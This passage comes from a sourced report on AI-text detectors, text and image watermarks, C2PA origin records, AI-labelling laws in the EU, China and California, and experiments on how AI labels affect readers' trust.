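For the AI-edited abstracts, Gemini was told to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Flagging such an abstract is correct if an editor wants to know whether a model changed the wording, but it is a false accusation if the editor takes the flag to mean that the author didn't do the work, or if the rules allow this kind of help. Jabarian and Imas could find almost no errors with similar software because they didn't test edited text. Together, the two studies show that Pangram rarely flags unaided human writing but can't tell permitted editing from forbidden drafting.

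Karr and colleagues also asked a small general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge the abstracts, and it flagged 47 percent of the originals from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* found that the most capable general models rarely mistook a fully human document for AI. Pasting a suspicious essay into a chatbot may therefore give a reasonable answer or a nearly worthless one, depending on the model.

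### Edited text

Detectors differ most on edited text. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Binoculars and a similar program, set to a false positive rate of 1 percent, caught 91 to 94 percent of text that a model wrote directly, but only 15 to 31 percent of human text that a model rewrote. Edited text keeps many of the author's own improbable words, which raise its perplexity.

A classifier can detect AI-edited text better if its training data includes such text, but the evidence is weaker than for text that AI wrote from scratch. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), only AI text written from scratch differs from human writing in consistent ways. Individual words can still help. For example, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in the AI-edited texts as in the human ones.

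Detectors also produce more false alarms when partial AI use counts as a positive result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but their false positive rates rose when "mixed" labels counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when low-confidence results were also included. A school that treats a "mixed" label as proof of misconduct therefore can't rely on the low error rate measured for the "AI" label.

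### New models

A trained classifier can also fail when a new model writes differently from those in its training data. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They trained detectors on the originals and rewrites, and set each detector to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. A detector typically caught 99.9 percent of the rewrites from the version it was trained on.

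Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites from 18 of 20 newer models. But they caught just 26.6 percent of those from GPT-5 and 3.8 percent of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These two models' vocabulary had changed the most from that of their closest predecessors. A detector that has learned to recognise an older model's characteristic words loses that evidence when the next model stops using them. Detectors trained on newer models can also fail on older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

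An institution could run a separate detector for every version and flag any abstract that at least one of them flagged. With 23 detectors, this wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. If each detector had a false positive rate of 1 percent and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be about 21 percent (1 − 0.99²³), but the real errors overlapped. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

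Pangram showed a similar weakness. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. In Epoch AI's test, the same version of Pangram caught every AI passage written from a simple prompt. The two tests used different models, and the rewritten abstracts kept the content of human originals. Both good and bad results should therefore be rechecked when a new model comes out.

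### Short texts and other languages

Short texts give a detector less evidence. If words varied independently, an average over 50 words would vary about three times as much by chance as an average over 500. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages under 50 words. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5 percent for restaurant reviews and 1.9 percent for Amazon reviews. GPTZero missed up to 13 percent of AI-generated Amazon reviews and 44 percent of one model's news passages, although the news figure seems to come from only nine passages. Originality.ai did not score some of the texts because they were too short, which is safer than giving an unreliable score.

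Masrour and colleagues warn that false positives are more likely for bullet-point lists, instructions, templated writing and dense equations, and they recommend checking plain text instead of PDFs. PDFs can make human writing look more like AI because software that reads text from a page image can add symbols that AI models often use, according to *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical papers.

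In languages other than English, detectors fail mainly by missing AI text. On a multilingual test collection, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 15 percent of AI-generated texts, the free Open Pangram 36 percent and the commercial Pangram 4 71 percent. The AI texts came from models of about 2023, so the rates for current chatbots may differ. Hans and colleagues had already found that Binoculars often passed AI text in Arabic, Bulgarian, Russian and Urdu as human. They attributed this to the language models it uses, which predict the next word poorly in those languages. Detectors remain untested in many languages. More than half of the non-English pages in the web survey by Visokay and colleagues were in languages that none of their test collections covered.

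Translation can make a detector more or less likely to flag a text as AI-generated. In the translation test by Russell and colleagues, AI scores fell by an average of 13 percent, with the largest drop in Vietnamese. Pangram, however, reports slightly more false positives on human writing translated with Google Translate. Its published false positive rate for translated academic texts is 0.17 percent, or one text in 600.

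### Writers who learned English later

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, summarised by Hans and colleagues. Commercial detectors of that time wrongly flagged 48 to 76 percent of essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, and people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which are easy to predict.

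Later detectors did much better in similar tests. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners, before and after their grammar was corrected. It correctly classified 99.67 percent of each set, so the learners' mistakes and simpler grammar made no difference. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays in the Liang collection.

Liang's figures are therefore a poor guide to current detectors. But a detector that made no errors on 91 essays could still have a true error rate of up to about 3 percent, far above the rate that Pangram advertises for academic writing. The essays have also been public since 2023, and Masrour and colleagues themselves warn that developers can easily train on public tests. People who write in a second language have more reason to ask a chatbot to polish their English, so a detector with no bias against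 their unaided writing could still flag them more often for using help that their school allows.

### Deliberate rewriting

Rewriting AI text to avoid detection defeats most detectors. In the study by Karr and colleagues, fewer than 4 percent of the AI-rewritten abstracts were still flagged after such rewriting. It can also corrupt facts. Wang and colleagues found that it changed or removed at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65 percent of the documents that contained any.

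### What the error rates allow

Detectors are most reliable when estimating how common AI text is in a large collection. Researchers can correct the total for known error rates, and the estimate doesn't depend on any single text. Russell and colleagues used the detector Pangram this way on 186,507 newspaper articles, but they say they make no claim about who wrote any particular article.

A detector can also help an editor decide what to read first. In the pool of 10,000 items where 1 percent are AI-generated, the editor would check only the 189 flagged items, 90 of which are AI-generated. More than half of the flags are wrong, but this does little harm if a flag leads only to a check of the sources. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it can accept and then set the threshold to stay below it. This requires a large set of the institution's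 own texts that are known to be human-written, such as essays from before ChatGPT.

A second detector adds useful evidence if it makes different mistakes from the first. Visokay and colleagues compared Open Pangram with Binoculars on 1.77 million webpages from before 2022, so nearly every flag was an error. The two programs had 5,278 flagged pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Two products from the same company help less. On one English test collection, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4 percent of those that Open Pangram had caught.

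Acting against one author on a score alone is much harder to justify. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen papers in one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 without review, 18.4 percent of the submissions. At the false positive rate they measured, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one paper on average even if all of the roughly 970 submissions were entirely human, so most of the rejected papers probably did contain AI text. But the score doesn't show whether a model invented the argument or only improved the author's English. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation.

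In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a decision when Visokay and colleagues described the case. The detector's result was a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to decide the outcome.

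## Watermarks, origin records and disclosure rules

A detector's result is a guess about where a text came from, based only on the text itself. The company that runs a generative model can make this guess unnecessary by marking the output as the model produces it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content that software can later find. An origin record is signed data attached to a file that describes how the file was made and changed.

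The error rate of a watermark check is calculated using probability theory, while a detector's error rate depends on which sample texts its developers collected. A formal or simple style doesn't raise the watermark check's error rate, so people who write unaided in a second language should face no extra risk of being wrongly flagged. But a check works only on output from companies that add a watermark, and each company's checker usually finds only that company's watermark.

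### How a text watermark works

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the simplest watermark. Software combines a secret key with the preceding token (a word or part of a word) to produce a number that looks random, then uses that number to split the possible next tokens into two groups of equal size. It slightly raises the scores of one group, the favoured tokens, and the model then chooses the next token as usual. The groups change at every step, so readers see nothing odd.

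The effect depends on how much choice the model has. If the favoured words had a combined probability of *p*, the higher scores change it to:

new probability = *p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

Here *m* is the strength of the boost. If *m* is 1.86, favoured words with a combined probability of 50 percent rise to 65 percent. But after "2 + 2 =", the model is almost certain to write "4". If "4" is outside the favoured group, the boost raises the favoured words' combined probability from perhaps 1 percent to 1.8 percent. The model still writes "4", and that position adds almost nothing to the watermark.

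Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the favoured words. In unmarked text, about half the words will be favoured by chance. If *g* of *n* words are favoured, the test statistic is:

z = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured words above the expected half, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. With 130 favoured words out of 200, z is 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would have a count that high.

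Longer texts give clearer results. If 65 percent of the words are favoured, z is about 2.1 for 50 words, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. A checker with a false positive rate of 1 percent flags texts with a z above 2.33, so it would miss more than half of the marked 50-word notes. The calculation assumes that each word is separate evidence, which isn't true when a text repeats a phrase, so a careful checker counts the phrase only once.

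Editing weakens the watermark quickly because each replaced word also spoils the evidence from the next word. The checker needs the original preceding word to repeat the split. If someone replaces 50 of the 200 words at random, only about 56 percent of the words (0.75 × 0.75) still count towards the watermark, and z falls to about 2.4. If each split depended on the four preceding words, only 24 percent would still count, and z would be about 1.

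### SynthID in text and images

Google has used a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Claude models would use a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model normally uses a random number to choose between equally suitable words. With the watermark, that number comes from the key and a few preceding words.

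SynthID-Text does this with a tournament. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "overcast" a probability of 60 percent and "grey" 40 percent. The software draws two candidates at random with these probabilities. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score wins. In 52 percent of draws both candidates are the same word, so the key makes no difference. In the other 48 percent the scores can affect which word wins, and the winner has a score of 1 three quarters of the time. The average score of the chosen words is therefore 0.62, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text, and a checker looks for this difference. Because each word is equally likely to get the higher score, "overcast" still wins 60 percent of the time overall. The real system runs several rounds, which strengthens the signal.

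Google's largest published test measured whether users noticed any loss of quality. The company added the watermark to some of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran this test itself and published only totals. The test also used a setting that keeps each word's overall probability the same, so equal quality was expected.

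Outside researchers can't switch the watermark on and off in Gemini or Claude, so Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's public version on two small open models. They had the models answer 500 questions and write programs for 364 coding problems, with and without the watermark. They also produced a second unmarked set with different random numbers, to see how much unmarked output normally varies.

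| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose caught, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Programs that worked, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The detection figures are for a false positive rate of 1 percent. In prose, the watermark changed the text no more than a new set of random numbers did. It may have lowered Llama's score on code by about three points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Detection on code was close to guessing, partly because a quarter or more of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. The researchers scored texts by a simple average. Google also supplies a trained checker that might catch more of the watermarked text.

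OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, for the new European rules. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes the method as combining the two-group idea with a way of keeping the model's probabilities unchanged, while limiting how much variety the model loses. The paper finds that these changes make the mark harder to detect. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the company detected the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages with a target false positive rate of 1 percent, but in only 17 percent after a quarter of the words had changed.

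As with a detector, a flag at that false positive rate is weak evidence when marked text is rare. A stricter threshold would make a flag much stronger evidence but would miss more marked text.

**SynthID for images** uses two neural networks that Google trained together. One changes pixels by amounts too small to see, and the other detects those changes. During training, the software crops, compresses and otherwise alters the marked pictures, so the networks learn patterns that survive such edits. In a 2025 paper, Google's researchers reported that the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In their tests, a version for outside partners did better than other published watermarks on picture quality and resistance to common edits. Google keeps the detection network secret to make the mark harder to remove, which also makes these results hard for outsiders to repeat.

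### What an origin record contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for origin records, which it calls Content Credentials. When a generator that supports the standard saves a picture, it writes a short statement that identifies the tool and records that AI made the image. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel does. The company that runs the tool then signs both with a private key that only it holds. If somebody edits the picture in software that also supports the standard, the software adds a new signed entry that refers to the earlier one.

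To check the record, a viewer's software recalculates the hash to see whether the picture has changed since it was signed, tests the signature with the company's public key, and looks the company up on a list of trusted signers. Anyone can do this for Claude's images with a free tool from Anthropic. A valid record shows who signed it and that the file is unchanged, but not that the picture is accurate. For example, someone can use a camera that signs its photos to photograph a fake on a screen, and the signature will still be valid.

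The record is easily lost because screenshots and many platforms' resized copies leave out the attached data. If a platform copies the old record onto a resized picture, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The standard therefore allows a watermark that points to a copy of the record in a database, so software can find the record even after the attached data is gone. Free-form text has no file to hold a record, so it depends on watermarks alone.

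### How many marks are added and how many survive

Companies have adopted the marks faster than platforms have shown them to users. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* calls industry adoption uneven. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to its images since 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as Google's partners on SynthID.

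Membership doesn't guarantee that a platform will tell its users when content is AI-generated. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The same month, the publication Indicator reported an audit in which several major platforms had labelled only about 30 percent of 516 AI-generated posts. Both tests measured visible labels, and viewers learn nothing from a record that a platform keeps but doesn't show them. The tests predate the European deadlines, so the rates may have improved since.

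### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives many reasons why Claude's output may carry no detectable mark. The passage may be too short or date from before Anthropic marked that model's output, or someone may have paraphrased it or mixed it with other writing. With six of the older models, changing the settings that control how randomly the model picks words can also weaken the watermark. OpenAI gives similar reasons for images and audio, including compression, cropping and lost data. The content may also come from a model that has no watermark.

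The absence of a detected watermark is weak evidence that a site contains no AI text. Suppose that 35 percent of new websites contain AI text, as Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, and that half of those use a watermarked model. A checker that detects 40 percent of the marked sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones would find 70 of the 350 AI sites among 1,000 new sites and miss 280. About 644 human-written sites would also pass. A site that passed would therefore still have a 30 percent chance of containing AI text, only five points lower than before the check.

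Most readers can't run this check on text. Anthropic offers its text checker only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law.

### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act treats providers of AI systems separately from the people and organisations that publish the results. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2, a delay that has now ended. Jarovsky, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

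Providers don't have to mark standard editing, such as grammar corrections. The Commission's final guidelines also exempt translations, but not summaries or substantial rewrites, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Claude marks translations anyway, because it writes every word of them.

Article 50(4) requires publishers to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. A deepfake is AI-generated or altered imagery or sound that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the delay to December did not cover these labels, so the requirement has applied since August.

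Publishers don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it or had editorial control, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, this exception is narrow, and a routine or token review isn't enough. In principle, the exception therefore separates checked from unchecked text, much as Dwyer's definition of slop does. Ricardo Hausmann's AI-condensed column in the Financial Times would presumably need no label, but a news story that nobody had read before publication would need one.

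In practice, the publisher decides whether its own review was good enough. A regulator would need evidence from inside the company to settle a dispute like the one over editing at Brown Brothers Media. Small newspapers that now seldom disclose AI use could also claim to review every article.

A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, explains how companies can comply. Providers that sign it agree to use both signed records and watermarks where the type of content allows, and to offer checking tools. They have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark checks work together. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's list of providers doesn't include Midjourney or xAI, but the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

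#### China

China's labelling rules for AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes took effect on September 1, 2025. Services that generate such content must put a hidden label in the file's data and, in specified cases, add a visible or audible one. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and tell the audience whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. A user can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of the request.

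#### California

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2, 2026, after legislators postponed it from January. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put hidden data in their output, let users add a visible label and offer a free checking tool. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must also show users the origin data they find and, where technically possible, avoid knowingly deleting it.

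#### What the rules reach

| Rule | AI-written text | AI images and video | Visible to the audience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Most, apart from very short or lightly edited text | Yes | No |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Public-interest text without proper human review | Deepfakes | Yes |
| China's measures | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| California's act | No | Yes, from large generators | If the user chooses |

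None of these rules depends on quality, and only the EU's exception for reviewed text depends on effort. The marking duty in Article 50(2) could cover most low-effort content from commercial tools in Europe, but it also covers careful work made with the same tools. The visible labelling rules cover much less of it. A video of a talking cat would not pass as authentic, so it is probably not a deepfake. A roofing company's web page is rarely about a matter of public interest, and a pointless report sent to a colleague isn't published. China's rules, as written, cover the widest range of public material, including cat videos. California's rules would have covered the Baltimore Sun's cartoons if a large generator produced them, but would not have covered any of the AI-written articles on Space Daily.

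Companies also leave gaps in how they apply the marks. When OpenAI introduced its text watermark in October, it planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. Businesses that connect their own software to its models had to opt in, according to Rijo. A content farm that produces thousands of articles automatically would probably connect this way and has no reason to opt in. Anthropic, by contrast, marks output worldwide because it cannot reliably limit the watermark to one region.

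### The case for mandatory marking and the objections

The best argument for a legal duty to watermark AI text is that a company loses customers if it does so when its competitors don't. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. When Anthropic announced its own, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool advertised as removing the mark collected more than ten thousand stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. If every provider has to mark its output, customers gain less by switching.

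Marking also works better against slop than against deliberate deception. Someone who publishes a chatbot's answer without reading it is unlikely to rewrite every sentence, so the watermark should survive. A search engine or platform with access to the checkers could then find large amounts of unedited text with little effort. It would still have to judge the quality of the pages, because a careful writer may also leave a model's wording unchanged.

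The main weakness in this argument is that watermarks are easy to evade. A content farm can run its articles through a second, unmarked model for almost nothing, or use a downloadable model and switch the watermark off. Dolezal and colleagues therefore doubt that watermark mandates will be adequate, and suggest systems that let people prove that a human made something, though someone could defeat these too by retyping a chatbot's text. Marking is less useful against organised publishers, but it can still work for the many small businesses and office workers who have no reason to evade it.

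Some critics object to any change in the wording. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up "an iota of clarity" to hide clues about a text's origin. The tests on prose found no such loss, though they can't rule out a very small one. Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, says quality suffers only in very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, with major providers.

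A watermark can also cast suspicion on honest work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by people could carry a watermark after Claude cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for a reliable signal, but it admits that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A school or employer that treats the watermark as proof of authorship will therefore make the same mistake as one that relies on a detector score.

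Companies also ask the public to trust claims that outsiders can't check. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user. But a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by testing which key fits, and Nemecek and colleagues explain that no outside experiment could reveal this. They found no evidence that any company does this. They call for independent audits of the keys, published error rates and a way to challenge a result without relying on the company that produced it. These demands seem reasonable for a system that the law requires, and a company could meet most of them without revealing its key.

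PPC Land reports that Meta, which signed the code, worries about a growing number of labels "overwhelming people". This concern applies to visible labels, not hidden marks. Readers seem to want more disclosure than the law requires, though labels may also lower their trust in accurate work. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses a study of 34 news readers, 24 of whom wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. The EU's exception for reviewed text would leave many of the articles they had in mind unlabelled.

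## Effects on readers' trust

People usually trust work slightly less when it is labelled as AI-generated, even if the work is accurate. The effect varies widely in size between experiments, and in some the label makes no difference.

A label can also affect more than the work that carries it. Suppose a local newspaper marks an article as AI-generated. A reader might believe the article less, think less of the newspaper, start to doubt accurate reports in other papers, or lose some trust in news altogether. These effects can occur separately. Someone who trusts news less in general may even read a favourite newspaper more, because the alternatives seem worse. Most experiments measure trust in the labelled item. Some also measure trust in the person or outlet behind it, but few measure trust in other people's work or in news in general.

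### The average effect of a label

Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies that compared reactions to news with an AI label and news with a human one. The AI label slightly lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang (2024) also found a small loss of credibility across 30 experiments, but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news in other ways. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a third analysis, of experiments on AI-generated misinformation. Labels again lowered credibility modestly on average, but their effect varied so much with medium, design and setting that the analysis warns against relying on labels alone.

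Reactions to AI vary widely across a broader set of 440 results from 172 studies, which cover fields such as health care, finance and entertainment. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to a human alternative. (The standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ from one another.) With a gap that small, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would still be more favourable than a randomly chosen person responding to a human about 44 percent of the time.

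In a new study of the same kind, the true effect could plausibly lie between −1.20 and +0.78 standard deviations. If effects follow a bell curve with this average and spread, people would prefer the AI version in about a third of settings. People rated AI lower than a human expert (−0.27) but about the same as an ordinary person (0.01). They also penalised AI that worked largely on its own (−0.28) more than AI with a limited role (−0.05). These studies may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that an AI label harms a newspaper more if readers expect a professional reporter.

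The two analyses of news reached opposite results on how the text's real author affects readers' reactions. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when people had written the articles, while Wang and Huang found that evaluations fell more when a machine had written them. The analyses measured partly different reactions, and both patterns come from comparing separate studies, so neither is a good basis for advice to publishers.

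### What readers take a label to mean

Many readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no person was involved. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi, who linked people's doubts about labelled headlines to this assumption. The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them.

A label meant to help people avoid false claims should lower belief in those claims more than in true ones. But in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels only on false claims. They showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while a label that called the image altered, manipulated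 or fabricated reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of misleading people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the posts.

In a 2024 online experiment in China, researchers had GPT-4 write eight posts about health and food in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four based on known rumours. They randomly showed the 433 participants each post with or without a red notice saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts.

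The notice may have made people less sure of their judgement. The researchers had picked accurate posts that people found convincing and false ones that they mostly didn't, so less certainty would move both ratings towards the middle. This could also explain why labels worked better on the misleading images. A picture seems to prove that something happened until it is labelled. A reader who finds out that AI wrote a post about washing vegetables learns much less about whether the advice is wrong.

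Labels may matter less for arguments. Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message from GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with an AI label than with a human one, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger, so the difference could be due to chance. The results with an AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet the researchers found no significant difference in how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

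However, the design favoured AI. The label credited an "expert AI model", the researchers had corrected any factual errors, and few people had firm views on the policies. Readers can also weigh an argument without trusting its author, but they have to trust a reporter's account of a council meeting.

### The cost to whoever discloses

People also lower their opinion of the person or company that used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, on tasks ranging from communication and data analysis to art. In every experiment, those who disclosed AI use were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 percent after its advertisements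 disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20 percent.

Trust fell even when people disclosed they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. According to LeeYouk, it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether the work was done in a proper way. A client who pays for a designer's skill may feel cheated by AI use even if the design is good. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. The broader set of 172 studies gives this some support. The average penalty was 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in later ones, though AI systems also improved in that time, which may explain some of the drop. Schilke and Reimann say in their account for the University of Arizona that it is unclear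 whether the penalty will fade.

The amount of detail in a news outlet's AI disclosures may affect readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people short articles on politics and lifestyle from a fictional outlet. ChatGPT had lightly edited some articles and largely written the others. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. Later articles came with either a one-line notice or a paragraph listing what the AI had done, with a statement that people had reviewed the text and an address for reporting errors.

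Trust was about the same with the one-line notice as with no notice. With the detailed notice, participants rated the article and the outlet lower on a questionnaire, and fewer said they would subscribe. Yet about two thirds of them preferred the detailed version. Participants could also spend tokens to see an article's source, and they did so more often with either notice, especially the detailed one. In interviews, they mostly said they had checked sources because the topic interested them, so checking isn't a simple measure of distrust.

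With only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line notice. The detailed notice also revealed more AI use. For a lightly edited article, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed notice mentioned structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may therefore have reacted to how much the AI had done rather than to how much the outlet told them.

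Outlets could reduce the loss of trust by listing their sources and explaining why they used AI. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted articles with an AI label less, even though they judged them accurate and fair. The loss of trust was smaller when the articles listed their sources. LeeYouk cites work by Li and Lu, which found that people trusted a news organisation less when it used AI-generated images instead of photographs. People reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money.

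Lower trust is sometimes justified. Most of these experiments compare identical work, so the label alone causes the difference in trust. Outside an experiment, readers can also use a label to judge the work's likely quality. In the audit of American newspapers, AI-generated articles were far more likely than human-written ones to contain invented or wrong facts. A reader who knew nothing else about two articles would be right to trust the AI-generated one less. That lower trust is unfair if an editor has checked the article properly, but readers can't tell this from a short AI label.

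### When readers decide for themselves

Much AI-generated material carries no visible label, so readers often have to guess. In a University of Warwick working paper, *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) studied how such guesses affect trust in a publisher. In their experiment, 2,870 UK adults read the same article about protests in California, from the news site The Conversation. Participants randomly saw either the original agency photograph or a close copy made with the image generator DALL·E, with or without a credit or label under it. They then chose whether to receive the site's newsletter, said whether they thought the image was AI-generated, and rated the site.

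| Image shown | Wanted the newsletter | Said the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, with credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, with label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI image nor the label significantly changed demand for the newsletter. The experiment was large enough to rule out big average effects, but it could have missed an effect of about five percentage points.

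The researchers then separated people who had identified their image correctly from those who hadn't. Demand was about 10 points higher with the AI image than with the photograph among people who were wrong, and about 10 points lower among those who were right. Adena and colleagues conclude that AI images increase engagement when people don't notice them and reduce it when people do.

This comparison can't prove that, because the correct answer depends on which image people saw. "Real" is correct for the photograph, and "AI" is correct for the AI image. Suppose the image itself has no effect on demand, but 32 percent of people who answer "AI" want the newsletter, compared with 42 percent of those who answer "real":

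| | Answered "AI" | Answered "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the photograph | 32% (wrong) | 42% (right) |
| Saw the AI image | 32% (right) | 42% (wrong) |

In this invented example, demand among people who were right is 10 points lower with the AI image (32 percent against 42), while among people who were wrong it is 10 points higher. This reproduces the study's result even though the image itself has no effect on demand. The real data fit this explanation, because when the researchers grouped people by their answers, demand hardly differed between the two images.

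The two 10-point differences therefore come from one finding, that people who thought the image was AI-generated wanted the newsletter less. Their belief may have put them off, but they answered the question about the image after deciding about the newsletter. Someone who disliked the article or already distrusted the site might have refused the newsletter and suspected the image for the same reason. Others may have used the suspicion to justify their refusal.

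To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers used the label on the AI image, which they had assigned at random. Adding it raised the share of people who answered "AI" by about 10 points more than adding a credit to the photograph did. The basic calculation is:

effect of believing the image is AI = change in demand / change in the share who believe it

If this extra shift in belief came with a one-point fall in demand, for example, the estimated effect of the belief would be a 10-point fall. The study's actual estimate for demand was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while its estimate for the site's perceived quality was negative and statistically significant. The method assumes that the label affects opinions only by changing what people believe about the image, but some readers might also credit the site for its honesty.

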